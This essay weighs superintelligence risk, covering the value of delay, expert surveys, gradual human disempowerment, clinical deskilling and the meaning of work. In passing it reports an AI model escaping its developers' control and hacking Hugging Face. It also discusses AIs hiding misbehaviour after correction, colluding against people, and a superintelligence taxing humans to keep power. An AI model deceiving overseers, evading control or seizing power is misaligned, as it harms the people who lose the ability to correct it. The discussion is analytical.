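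People who want to avoid all these outcomes may still have to choose between them. A classical utilitarian might accept a future in which some people live in torment if far more are happy. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture might prefer no future at all. Engineers who built an AI to keep humanity alive no matter what would make extinction less likely, but might raise the risk of something worse. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for precautions that reduce one risk without increasing the other.

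### What it is worth to wait

Irreversible choices deserve extra caution when people can learn something by waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out why in 1974, as did Henry in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that could become farmland. A government knows what crops the land would produce, but not whether the forest contains anything valuable, such as plants with useful genes. It can still clear the trees later if it finds nothing, but it can't get the old forest back once they are gone. An analyst who compares only clearing the forest now with preserving it for ever misses the option value, which is what people gain by keeping the choice open while they learn.

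The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has an 80% chance of being safe. Launching it is worth +100 if it is safe and −300 if it is unsafe, and never launching is worth 0. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = +20 on average, so it seems better than never launching. But people could also wait, losing 10 through the delay, and launch only if the system passed a test.

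| Choice | If safe (80%) | If unsafe (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Wait for a perfect test | +90 | −10 | +70 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of unsafe systems | +90 | −10 or −310 | +40 |

If waiting did no harm, the perfect test would raise the average to +80, compared with +20 for launching now. Waiting for that test is therefore better if the delay lowers the average by less than 60. The test that catches half of unsafe systems would raise the average to +50 if waiting did no harm, so waiting for it is better if the delay lowers the average by less than 30.

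Waiting helps here only because of what people learn. If they learned nothing, they would lose 10 by waiting and then face the same gamble, leaving them with +10. A test that caught half of unsafe systems but also rejected a quarter of safe ones would give +20, no better than launching now. Irreversibility also matters, because if engineers could switch off an unsafe system after losing only 20, launching now would be worth +76, more than waiting even for the perfect test.

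The OECD found few attempts to measure option value in practice. In one, a study of Costa Rican forests, it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. In this example too, almost everything depends on an ordinary cost, the −300 assigned to a failed launch. On Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, that loss would be only about −3 on the same scale. A perfect test would then add only 0.6 to the average, because people who shelved the unsafe system would keep their 40 years but still die of old age. The test would add about 21 if engineers could use the results to repair the system and then launch it. On these figures, the main reason to wait is to let engineers make the system work.

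Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone built anything. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, consider cases where it depends on development. A company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California. This strengthens the case for some development, though a few exploratory wells may be enough. By contrast, biologists can find out whether wild plants have medical uses without anyone building on the land.

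AI safety research has something in common with both. Researchers can learn a lot from existing systems, but they may not know how a superintelligence behaves until they have one. Weaker systems can serve as exploratory wells only if they fail in the same ways as stronger ones. If some dangerous behaviour appears only once a system can escape control, the first test to reveal it could also cause the disaster. Fisher and Hanemann stress that an irreversible choice can still be the right one. Losing options reduces the benefit of going ahead, but the remaining benefit can still outweigh the costs.

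### Precaution and the deaths during a delay

Some people prefer a simpler rule, the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people would object to this version. A stronger one requires the builders of a new technology to show that it is safe before they use it, much as the Future of Life Institute's statement does for superintelligence.

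In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein argues against the strong version of the precautionary principle because it can forbid every option. If a country rejects nuclear power as too risky, it may burn more coal, which also kills people. The principle forbids launching superintelligence because it might kill everyone, but it also forbids a ban because people would die whom superintelligence might have saved.

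In defence of precaution, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. For instance, a country could avoid some offshore drilling by conserving energy, without taking on a comparable risk. This argument works well against an oil company but less well against superintelligence, because disease and ageing are already killing people.

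Sunstein's own proposal, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is closer to option value. When regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. He would take further precautions against catastrophes, partly because people underestimate the importance of small chances of enormous loss. Regulators following this advice would still have to decide how much to give up, and the largest loss from delaying superintelligence would be the people who die before its medical benefits arrive.

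A woman who dies of cancer in the third year of a delay loses everything, and a cure in the fifth year won't bring her back. Anyone who says that launching superintelligence is special because nobody could undo it has to explain why her death, which nobody can undo either, should count for less.

A temporary ban might also become permanent. Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant, for example, never opened. The officials who enforced a ban on superintelligence would depend on it for their careers, while the researchers who knew how to build superintelligence would retire. Voters would blame a government that lifted the ban and caused a disaster, but they would hardly notice the cures they had never had. At today's rate, over six billion people would die during a century-long ban. Many of them have not been born yet, so those who want to protect future generations can't ignore the danger of a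 ban that never ends.

These points show that waiting does irreversible harm, but they don't make the two choices equal. Lives lost either way are irreplaceable. After a year's delay, though, the survivors can use what they have learned to decide whether to launch, wait longer or give up the project, a choice that extinction or lock-in would remove. Being able to correct mistakes doesn't help the people who die during the delay, but it can save lives later.

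How much extra weight irreversible harms deserve depends on whose interests count. On a strict person-affecting view, one death is as bad as another, so killing 8 billion people is as bad as about 130 years of ordinary deaths. The power to correct mistakes then matters only because it helps keep existing people alive and well. Someone who also cares whether humanity continues has a further reason to protect that power. But neither view makes it infinitely valuable, because a civilisation that always kept its options open would never use any of them.

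A permanent ban would also be easier to reverse than lock-in by an AI, because human governments would have to keep enforcing it and one large country could end it by changing its policy. Critics often complain that bans are fragile, but the same ban is unlikely to be both too fragile to work and impossible to end. The exception would be a ban imposed by a world authority that used advanced AI to enforce its rules and allowed no opposition, which could last as long as any other kind of lock-in.

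Suppose that, in the worked example, waiting might lead to a permanent ban, worth 0. This risk lowers the value of waiting, but waiting for the perfect test is still better than launching now unless the chance of a ban is above 62.5%. For the test that catches half of unsafe systems, the limit is 40%.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The example also assumed that 20% of launches would go wrong. Researchers have been asking one another about this risk since at least the early 1970s, when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered his question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

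For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent questions to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Respondents assumed that a machine existed that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then divided 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, they gave 24% to an extremely good outcome and 18% to an "extremely bad" one, which the survey described as existential catastrophe.

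The average depended heavily on who answered. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8% for 29 of the most-cited AI researchers and 6% for members of a Greek AI association. The response rate was 65% among the conference attendees but only 10% among the Greek association's members. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the people most worried about the subject may also have been the most willing to reply.

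Later surveys have been much larger. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This is good evidence that the worry is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that the chance is really 10%, because knowing how to build AI systems doesn't show that someone can predict what superintelligence would do.

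The best-known individual figures are personal judgements about different things. Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, from a social media post, covers only the next decade, while Hinton's 10 to 20% is usually quoted for the next 30 years. If Hubinger's risk continued at 10% a decade, it would reach 27% over 30 years, so the two estimates are further apart than they look. Tegmark's much higher figure, from an interview, is for losing control after an unrestrained race. It doesn't cover a slower project or how many people would survive.

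Sceptics often give no probability of disaster. Mitchell, for instance, described the limits of current systems instead. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad for one of the strongest arguments that AI will not rapidly improve itself into superintelligence. If he is right, people would have more time to notice problems, but slower development could still end badly.

None of these people can check their estimates against past launches, and many have read the same books and talked to one another, so their agreement counts for less than independent agreement would. Employees and critics of AI companies may also have reasons to give high or low numbers. But a decision may not require a precise estimate. In the worked example, it is worth giving up 10 for a perfect test if the risk is above about 3%, and for the test that catches half of unsafe systems if the risk is above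 about 7%. Hubinger and Hinton could therefore disagree about the exact risk and still both choose to wait.

AI systems escaped their developers' control in 2026, most notably when a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as CBS News reported. This shows that developers can't reliably keep even today's systems within the limits they set, which is a bad sign for controlling much more capable ones. It doesn't show that the model had a goal of harming people, or that it could have stopped them from shutting it down. People could still investigate and repair the damage. The incident should therefore raise estimates of how often control will fail more than estimates of how often those failures will be irreversible.

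### Reasons to expect less danger

An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. It accepts that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but points out that the same systems might rapidly develop a vaccine. It adds that AI might help prevent an asteroid strike, runaway climate change or mass starvation.

This is a real benefit, but its size depends on how large those dangers are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million from asteroids and comets, one in 1,000 from climate change, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI. These are guesses too, but if they are even roughly right, protection from asteroids would justify almost no risk from AI. Protection from pandemics would be a much stronger reason to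 accept some risk. But an attacker can release a virus as soon as it is ready, while defenders have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

The argument also gives little reason to oppose a short delay. If the other existential risks totalled 0.1% a year, as in the example from Binder's model, waiting ten years would add only about one percentage point of risk.

The Persuasion author also doubts that AI could improve itself without limit, since nearly all processes eventually level off. That is probably true, but AI could level off far above human ability. Jet aircraft stopped getting much faster decades ago, but they still fly much faster than any bird.

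Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, thinks we should expect to solve the problem of control. He distinguishes unsolved problems that we have good reason to think we will solve from those where we have no such reason. Electric car range was the first kind of problem. In 2016 no mass-market electric car could travel 600 km on one charge, but engineers knew roughly how to make better batteries. His example of the second kind is bringing back a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past, which nobody had any idea how to do. Agar puts control in the first group because he expects progress in AI to provide the solution. Delaying that progress would therefore delay the solution.

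Agar expects AIs to become capable agents gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. He thinks the first machines with harmful aims will be similarly clumsy, so people will notice and correct them, as parents correct a child. The makers of a cleaning robot that starts ramming people, for example, could reprogram it. He also expects more capable AIs to keep one another in check. He accepts that some risk would remain, but compares it with going for a jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is still good for most people.

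Agar was right about batteries, and electric cars passed 600 km within a few years. But engineers could measure the range of every new battery, and there was no risk of a battery deliberately hiding its faults. We have no equally clear measure of progress in controlling AI. An AI corrected for bad behaviour may stop it or may only hide it, as a child who gets into trouble for hitting may wait until her parents leave the room. Correction works only if the bad behaviour appears while the machine is still weak and removing it also removes the aim behind it. Several AIs might check one another, but they might also cooperate against people.

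In the Hugging Face incident, a system misbehaved while people could still respond, as Agar predicted, but its developers had not corrected the fault before it affected another company. Agar's reasoning supports continued work on systems that people can safely switch off, but gives much less support to building one that they can't. A jogger also risks only his own heart, while a company that launches superintelligence puts other people at risk.

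Even if people lost control of a superintelligence, they might survive. Thompson argues that it would rather tax people than destroy them, provided it cared enough about the future. Suppose that seizing everything would bring it 100 this year and 10 in every later year, because ruined people produce little, while a tax would bring it 30 every year. The AI would do better by taxing if it valued income a year away at more than about 78% of the same income now. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against making AIs care only about the short term, which some safety researchers propose in the hope of stopping them from seeking power.

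He also considers an AI that has only one chance to take what people make. If people produced only enough to live on, there would be little to steal, and the AI might have to pay them in advance for anything more. Even an AI better than people at everything might leave simple work to them and spend its time on harder problems.

But an AI with its own robots might not need people even for simple work. If the food and land that people need were worth more to the AI than anything people could make, it would gain nothing by keeping them. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it does to them, but by definition it would need nothing they could offer.

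So his model gives some reason to expect survivors, as long as people remain useful. But the AI's patience, which would protect them from being plundered, would also give it a reason to hold on to power. It could back itself up, outlive every opponent and go on collecting taxes, and its subjects would have no way to replace it.

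## Would people still run their own lives and societies?

People could lose control over their lives and societies without anyone seizing power. They might hand one decision after another to an AI because it made better decisions, and be healthier as a result.

### Three kinds of control

People use "control" to mean at least three things. Technical control is the ability to correct an AI or switch it off, political control is citizens' ability to change how their society works, and personal control is autonomy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the debate about losing control "diverse and divided", and it is probably divided partly because people use one word for different losses. For example, a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI has technical control, but his subjects have no political control.

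People could also lose control of AI while still being able to switch it off. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, imagines people relying on AI for a century to run transport, commerce and factories, until one day it turns itself off and the world goes dark. Turning it off themselves would have the same result, so people would hardly dare to. Formal authority can also lose its practical force. Every British law needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

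People can rely on something and still control it. A city, for example, depends completely on its water engineers but can replace them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and any realistic way to get it back.

### A doctor that is nearly always right

Suppose an AI doctor makes the right decision 99% of the time, compared with 95% for a good human doctor. A woman starts using it for high blood pressure, and the treatment works. When she finds a lump in her breast, she asks the AI again, and her doctor approves its advice, as he always does. After a few years he has so little practice at diagnosis that he couldn't spot the AI's mistakes. Her insurer then starts charging more to patients who refuse the AI's advice.

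Sleep, diet, work and stress all affect blood pressure, so the AI advises on those too. It tells her to give up the night shifts she enjoys and to leave a quarrelsome boyfriend. She does both, her blood pressure falls, and she can expect to live ten years longer. Engineers can still switch the system off, and she can still vote on health policy. But although every step was sensible and nobody forced her, she now makes few of the important decisions in her own life.

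The 99% figure also doesn't specify what the AI is right about. A patient with cancer of the larynx may have to choose between surgery, which offers better odds of survival, and radiotherapy, which saves her voice. When the American doctor Barbara McNeil and her colleagues put this choice to 37 healthy volunteers in 1981, about a fifth would have accepted worse odds to keep their voices. An AI that always chose the treatment with the best survival rate would be wrong for those people. It could ask what they wanted, or predict it, but some may not know how much their voices matter to them until they have to decide.

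### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could end up like this patient even if no AI tried to take power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people direct them by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without these.

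In August 1980, for example, strikes that spread from the Gdańsk shipyard forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union. The workers couldn't vote the government out, but it needed their work. Sixteen months later, it needed tens of thousands of soldiers and police to crush the union. A government with automated shipyards and an automated army wouldn't need the workers or the soldiers.

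Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to the economy first. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make what they want. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would disappear and companies would serve whoever had the money instead. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. In the milder version, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

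Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives governments a reason to educate and listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from dictatorships into democracies. As a warning, they cite rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens less.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The truth is a better warning, because Saudi citizens get free public health care but can't vote for a national government. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil money may do more to stop democracies from forming than to destroy established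 ones.

Ideas and customs survive only if people pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them. If AI systems produced most stories, news and arguments and spread them to one another, a harmful ideology could outlive the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues don't think human culture would necessarily wither, but they compare its future to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work but have little influence on the countries around them.

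These systems may not correct one another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for money just as it stopped needing them. Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. Two years later, voters elected a governor who had promised to restore it, so they still had some power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies would use their wealth to weaken that power too, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes.

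### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, finds the economic argument unconvincing. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that if human work became worthless, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest their money for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People would also still pay for culture, so they could keep demanding what they liked.

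Davidson accepts that most people could lose their power to a small elite, but he doesn't see how the elite would also lose power unless their AI was misaligned. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and they could ask a truthful AI what was coming and agree to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

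Even owners of capital can lose influence. English landowners kept their estates during the Industrial Revolution but lost power to factory owners. Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that hardly anyone now thinks the decline of the aristocracy was bad, so a peaceful decline in human power might not be bad either. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants have the same vote as everyone else, whereas humans who lost power to machines might have no effective vote.

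Davidson also describes how his optimism could prove wrong. About 20 leading companies and several rival blocs of countries would be too many parties to reach agreement easily. Customers might prefer AIs that flattered them and played down the danger. People who wanted the truth would use AI more cautiously, and so would control less and less of the economy.

The sociological objection to these scenarios is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out conflict, organised resistance and the chance that people will react in advance to what they expect AI to do. Some people have already reacted. In November 2026, Common Dreams reported a March Against AI Extinction in London and a call from Senator Sanders for a national moratorium on data centres.

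This makes a smooth, unnoticed slide less likely. But strikes and boycotts work best while companies still need workers and customers, so late resistance might achieve little. *How to Count AIs* (2026) offers the simpler reassurance that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Those powers would help only if elected politicians could understand what the AI systems running the government were doing and stop them.

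Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the problem by measuring AI's share of the economy, how many big corporate decisions it makes, how much it spends without supervision, and how complicated laws become. These figures would measure how much AI does but not whether people had lost influence, since a parliament could have AI draft every law and still give voters what they wanted.

A better test is whether governments still follow the public when the AI industry wants something different. Suppose labour's share of the American economy fell from 60% to 30%. If voters could still raise taxes on AI companies against the companies' wishes, that would be evidence against the theory. The theory would gain support if governments ignored large majorities more often as the share fell, and most often in the countries that had automated fastest. So far labour's share has been too stable to provide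 much of a test.

### An obedient superintelligence in a few hands

Solving alignment would not protect people from those who control the AI. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that a group of people might use AI to seize power. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed many accomplices, some of whom might refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, an order that obedient machines would have carried out.

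The same thing could happen between countries. Rendall and colleagues report fears that a state with superintelligence could find its rivals' nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile shield, and then dominate other countries. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures. Other analysts expect spies to steal the technology before its first owner could gain much from it.

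Power could also concentrate legally. If a few owners and officials no longer needed anyone else's labour, taxes or loyalty, they could gradually stop responding to what other people want. Davidson finds a coup more worrying because it would leave even fewer people in power.

An AI that does whatever its operators say is easy to correct, but it will also help them stage a coup. An AI that refuses illegal orders protects everyone else, but it might misread the law and refuse a legitimate correction. One compromise is to let any of several independent bodies, such as a court, a parliament and the company, stop the system, but to require all of them to agree before anyone changes its basic instructions. That would make the system hard to misuse, but it would also slow repairs.

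### What people forget how to do

A patient treated by an AI doctor is safer if her human doctor can still recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence that doctors may lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which they use a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

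Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the results. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the results and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

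The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate. Other differences between the patients could have lowered it, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination to 0.063. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

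Later research has been more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. The team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
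|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI for other patients, and that the effect wears off. But their study can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

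A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after they began using AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. However, doctors usually improve with practice, and over three years that improvement could hide some harm caused by AI.

Even if the Polish result is real, patients may be better off with the software. In 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises the detection rate by eight points when doctors use it and lowers it by six when they don't, it improves detection overall if they use it in more than about 43% of examinations. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different hospitals. It also leaves out the independent check that patients lose when doctors get worse at working alone.

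There is less evidence on how people use chatbots in their private lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for cases in which a user might come to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgements for her, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect her own values. The severe form of each problem appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

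Some users asked the AI to write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later regretted sending what the AI had written, and said things like "it wasn't me". Yet users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe risks, so training AI systems to earn approval may encourage people to defer to them more. These riskier conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

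The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because Sharma and colleagues couldn't see what happened after a conversation ended. Some of these users might otherwise have copied a friend's advice. Losing a skill also doesn't always reduce autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can't navigate by the stars but can still go wherever she wants with GPS.

### Is it good to decide for yourself?

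In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gives two main reasons for letting adults run their own lives. The first is that even an ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else does. An AI that had monitored her body and read her messages for 20 years might know more than she did, in which case this reason would no longer apply.

Mill's other reason is that choosing is part of a good life. He thinks judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger with use. He accepts that someone might be guided along a good path without using his own judgement, but asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" He imagines automatons that build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thinks replacing real people with them would be a considerable loss. On this view, the woman with the AI doctor has lost something even if all its advice is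 good.

We can imagine two equally happy women with identical jobs, marriages and friendships. One chose her life, and an AI arranged the other's. Anyone who thinks the first woman is better off believes that autonomy is good in itself. A sceptic can reply that we have learned to distrust people who want to choose for us, because they often choose badly or selfishly, and that we can't set that distrust aside when we imagine an AI that does neither. The example doesn't settle the matter, but a sceptic has to accept that the second woman has no reason to envy the first.

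Even someone who values autonomy only for its results has reasons to be careful with a wiser adviser. The AI might serve the company that sells it. If everyone follows the same AI, they all make the same mistakes, and nobody tries the alternative that would have revealed them. Mill defended "experiments of living" on similar grounds. These reasons would disappear only if people knew, without taking the adviser's word for it, that it was both wise and loyal.

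People already give up control to experts. A patient under general anaesthetic can't make decisions for several hours, but few would say she has lost her autonomy. She chose the operation, could have asked another surgeon, and could have changed her mind until she fell asleep. When she wakes up, the surgeon has no further say in her life. A patient with an AI doctor has no set point at which she takes back control. She can still withdraw her consent in theory, but in practice she may have no competent human doctor to go to and be unable to afford the higher premium.

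### More to choose from

Most people's choices are already narrow. A patient with kidney failure may spend four hours on a dialysis machine three times a week. A cleaner with two jobs has little time of her own, and a tenant facing eviction often can't afford a lawyer. Employers, landlords and relatives decide much of what such people do, often for their own benefit. A cure for kidney disease would free 12 hours of the patient's week, and free legal advice might save the tenant's home. Forty more healthy years could also give someone far more opportunity to direct her life than an AI adviser took away.

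Davidson goes further and says that not handing decisions over to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that better decisions could give them more effective control over what happens. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he also suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests.

This is a strong argument for using AI advice, but a weaker one for letting AI decide. An AI could tell the patient with throat cancer what each treatment would do and then leave the choice to her. She would have better information than any patient has today, and just as much autonomy. Whether people get this kind of adviser depends partly on what they want. If they prefer an AI that simply tells them what to do, as the approval ratings for Claude may indicate, companies have a reason to sell them one.

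### The price of a veto

A right to refuse the AI doctor would preserve some autonomy, but people would sometimes refuse good advice. Suppose that 1,000 patients each need one major decision, and that they choose a human doctor who is right 95% of the time over an AI that is right 99% of the time. They will suffer about 40 more wrong decisions, and if one wrong decision in ten is fatal, about four more of them will die. Because these patients chose the risk themselves, the right is fairly easy to defend for adults, but not for children or when a disease is contagious. Courts already let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, but usually order transfusions for children whose lives are in danger.

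Giving human doctors a veto over the AI would do more harm. The AI makes 100 mistakes in the 10,000 cases. If doctors caught half of them but also overturned 2% of its 9,900 correct decisions, they would correct 50 mistakes and create 198 new ones, causing about 15 more deaths. Most of the patients who died would have had no say in the matter.

The veto is insurance against AI failures. If a faulty update made the AI wrong 30% of the time, the same doctors would correct 1,500 mistakes and create only 140. The veto would reduce mistakes overall if such failures happened in more than about one year in ten. If doctors got out of practice and caught only a quarter of the AI's mistakes, failures would have to happen in more than one year in five for the veto to reduce mistakes overall.

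Keeping doctors in practice can also harm patients. If doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, the trial figures suggest they would miss adenomas in about eight of every 1,000 patients, though advanced growths in only about one. Hospitals could reduce the harm by having the AI check the recordings afterwards. They could also consult a second AI, but this would help only if it didn't make the same mistakes, so it would have to come from a different company and learn from different data.

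Human vetoes over governments and companies would be harder to keep. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI can own, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more by getting around rules that cost them more. A country that kept slower human decision-making could also fall behind one that didn't, and the most powerful countries might end up being those whose citizens had the least say.

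## Would life keep its meaning if little needed doing?

People could keep every vote and veto, live in perfect health, and still find that nobody needed them. A nurse replaced by a robot loses her wages and also the knowledge that her patients are better off because she came to work. If superintelligence did everything better than people could, a chemist who hoped to discover something and a man who mends his neighbours' bicycles would also find that their work was no longer needed. Nobody would have to make an effort to earn a living, discover anything or help others.

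In 1930, John Maynard Keynes warned that once people had solved the problem of scarcity, mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose" (quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The philosopher Harvey Lederman writes in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2026) that about once a week since ChatGPT's release, he has felt dread that everyone may soon lose their job. Many people share the assumption behind this dread. In an American poll cited by Chan, Bales and colleagues in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

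### Losing a job, and losing the point of everything else

A person without paid work can still raise children, learn Italian or coach a football team. Scripter (2026) writes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that a common response to worries about automation is that people can find the benefits of work elsewhere, often in better activities. This was easier to believe when machines mostly threatened dull work. In data from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying and meaningful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* finds no such pattern in data from 2023, because AI can now take over tasks from teachers, therapists and senior executives.

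In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) treats the loss of paid work, which he calls "shallow redundancy", as the easier problem. His solution is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, finds this persuasive, partly because Bostrom describes societies that have had such a culture.

Most of the book is about "deep redundancy", in which everything else loses its practical point too. Nobody would need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could condition people's muscles while they slept and an AI could edit a knowledge of Italian into their brains. Bostrom thinks an AI could even be a better parent than a human. The Independent quotes him as saying that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". These technologies could be millennia away, so people might have the medical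 gains for a long time before they faced deep redundancy.

The parenting example is less convincing than the others. A girl who looks for her father in the crowd at a football match wouldn't want a more attentive spectator in his place. People can be replaced when only the result matters, as in mending a bicycle, but love and friendship are usually for a particular person. Bostrom makes an exception for a child's drawing for her parents, which a better drawing could not replace. But a girl raised from birth by an ideal machine might not look for her father. He would then have lost his place in her life because someone chose to give it to the machine.

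### Bostrom's answers, and the objections

Bostrom offers a series of answers for people with increasingly demanding ideas of a meaningful life. The simplest is bliss. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes people who could walk through the woods feeling the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement of a great discovery at once. If they missed having a purpose, technology could also make them feel they had one.

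The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined an "experience machine" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to write the novel, not just feel as though we had. He also thought we want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person.

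Some of that reluctance may be attachment to the life people already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported an experiment in which he asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. Still, about half chose to leave without knowing whether their real lives were any good, which is hard to explain if only experience matters. Nozick's argument counts against a life of pure bliss, but not against everything in Bostrom's book, because Bostrom's utopia could also contain real friends and real mountains.

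Bostrom next suggests that people could spend their time appreciating art and science. They could have their minds improved until they understood Shakespeare as well as the best critics do, and then move on to works that no present human could follow. They might eventually run out of worthwhile art, and he suggests that they could then change what they found interesting. But someone who edits her own mind to stay fascinated is again close to artificial bliss.

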